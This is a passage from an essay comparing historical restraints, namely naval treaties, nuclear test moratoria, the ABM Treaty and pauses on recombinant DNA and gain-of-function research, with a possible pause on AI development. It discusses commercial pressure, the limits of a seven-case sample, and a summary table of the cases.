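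The pause on gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such proposals. Critics found the review secretive and too narrow. The 2017 rules let the work restart but did not settle whether it was worth the risk, and in May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a stricter policy.

In each of these cases, someone could write a rule separating acceptable experiments from unacceptable ones, or at least claim to, so scientists could see what they had to do to restart. No such rule would have satisfied the Japanese navy, which objected to the limit itself.

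### How much money was at stake

Some of these cases involved commercial pressure, but it was much weaker than it is in AI. American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against an agreement at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The public learned of this only because he sued them for more money in 1929. The conference failed, but mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed about cruisers. In Japan, the officers' ambitions seem to have mattered far more than the shipyards' profits.

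In 1974, hardly anyone was selling products made with recombinant DNA. In 1976, Boyer and a young investor founded Genentech, one of the first companies to sell them. It raised $35 million when it went public in 1980, which people thought was extraordinary. Anthropic's listing raised about 600 times as much, adjusted for inflation. The flu researchers of 2012 and 2014 had few investors, though their grants and reputations were at stake.

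A weapons laboratory's only customer is the government, which can pay it to do something else, while an AI company has millions of customers. A government could copy Stockpile Stewardship by paying for safety research, but this would be expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone was spending on computing at a rate of $17.8 billion a year, nearly as much as the United States spends on nuclear weapons work.

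### What so few cases can show

The restraints that ended under political pressure had opponents in lasting institutions. The Japanese navy, the Joint Chiefs and the Republican Party could all lose an argument one year and return to it the next. One government acting alone could also lawfully end each of these restraints. Rivals' behaviour mattered less than one might expect, since only the 1958 moratorium ended after a rival had resumed the forbidden activity.

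Work that a restraint still permitted could either relieve the pressure to end it or increase that pressure. Cruiser programmes kept Japanese officers occupied until 1930, and simulations have kept American weapons scientists occupied since the 1990s. Missile-defence research increased the pressure because it prepared the United States to leave the ABM Treaty. AI companies designing their next training run during a pause would be closer to the missile-defence case.

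Seven cases are too few to establish how often restraints fail. Three of the seven ended under political pressure. Even if the seven were a random sample of all such restraints, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that ended this way would run from 10 to 82 percent. The sample is not random, because these are famous cases, and some of them overlap. The two nuclear moratoria involve some of the same laboratories, and the two virus pauses involve some of the same scientists, so the cases provide less independent evidence than seven unrelated ones would.

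Historians also write more about restraints that people fought over. A 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed has lasted with little dispute because hardly anyone wanted to put them there. Including such cases would make restraint look more durable, but they would be a poor guide to a hold on AI, which many powerful people would want to end.

| Restraint | Who pressed for an end | Length | What led to the end | Work still allowed | Who gained from the restraint |
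|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | Japanese naval officers and nationalists | 1922 to 1936 | The treaty's date for giving notice | Cruisers, until 1930 | Japan, which could not outbuild America |
| First nuclear test moratorium | Joint Chiefs, laboratories, some in Congress | 1958 to 1961 | Soviet tests, after months of growing pressure | Weapons design without tests | The United States, which was ahead |
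| ABM Treaty | Republicans and supporters of missile defence | 1972 to 2002 | The 2000 election, with less opposition after 11 September | Research and one defended site | Both countries, which needed fewer warheads |
| Recombinant DNA pause | Molecular biologists | 7 months, 1974 to 1975 | Agreement on safeguards | Other genetic research | The public, and scientists who avoided a law |
| H5N1 pause | Flu researchers | 369 days, 2012 to 2013 | New safety rules in several countries | Other flu research | The public, if the danger was real |
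| Gain-of-function funding pause | Virologists | 38 months, 2014 to 2017 | A new review of proposals | Ten exempted projects | The public, if the danger was real |
| Second nuclear test moratorium | Some Republican officials and analysts | Since 1992 | Still in force | Simulation, small experiments and weapons production | The United States, which has the most test data |
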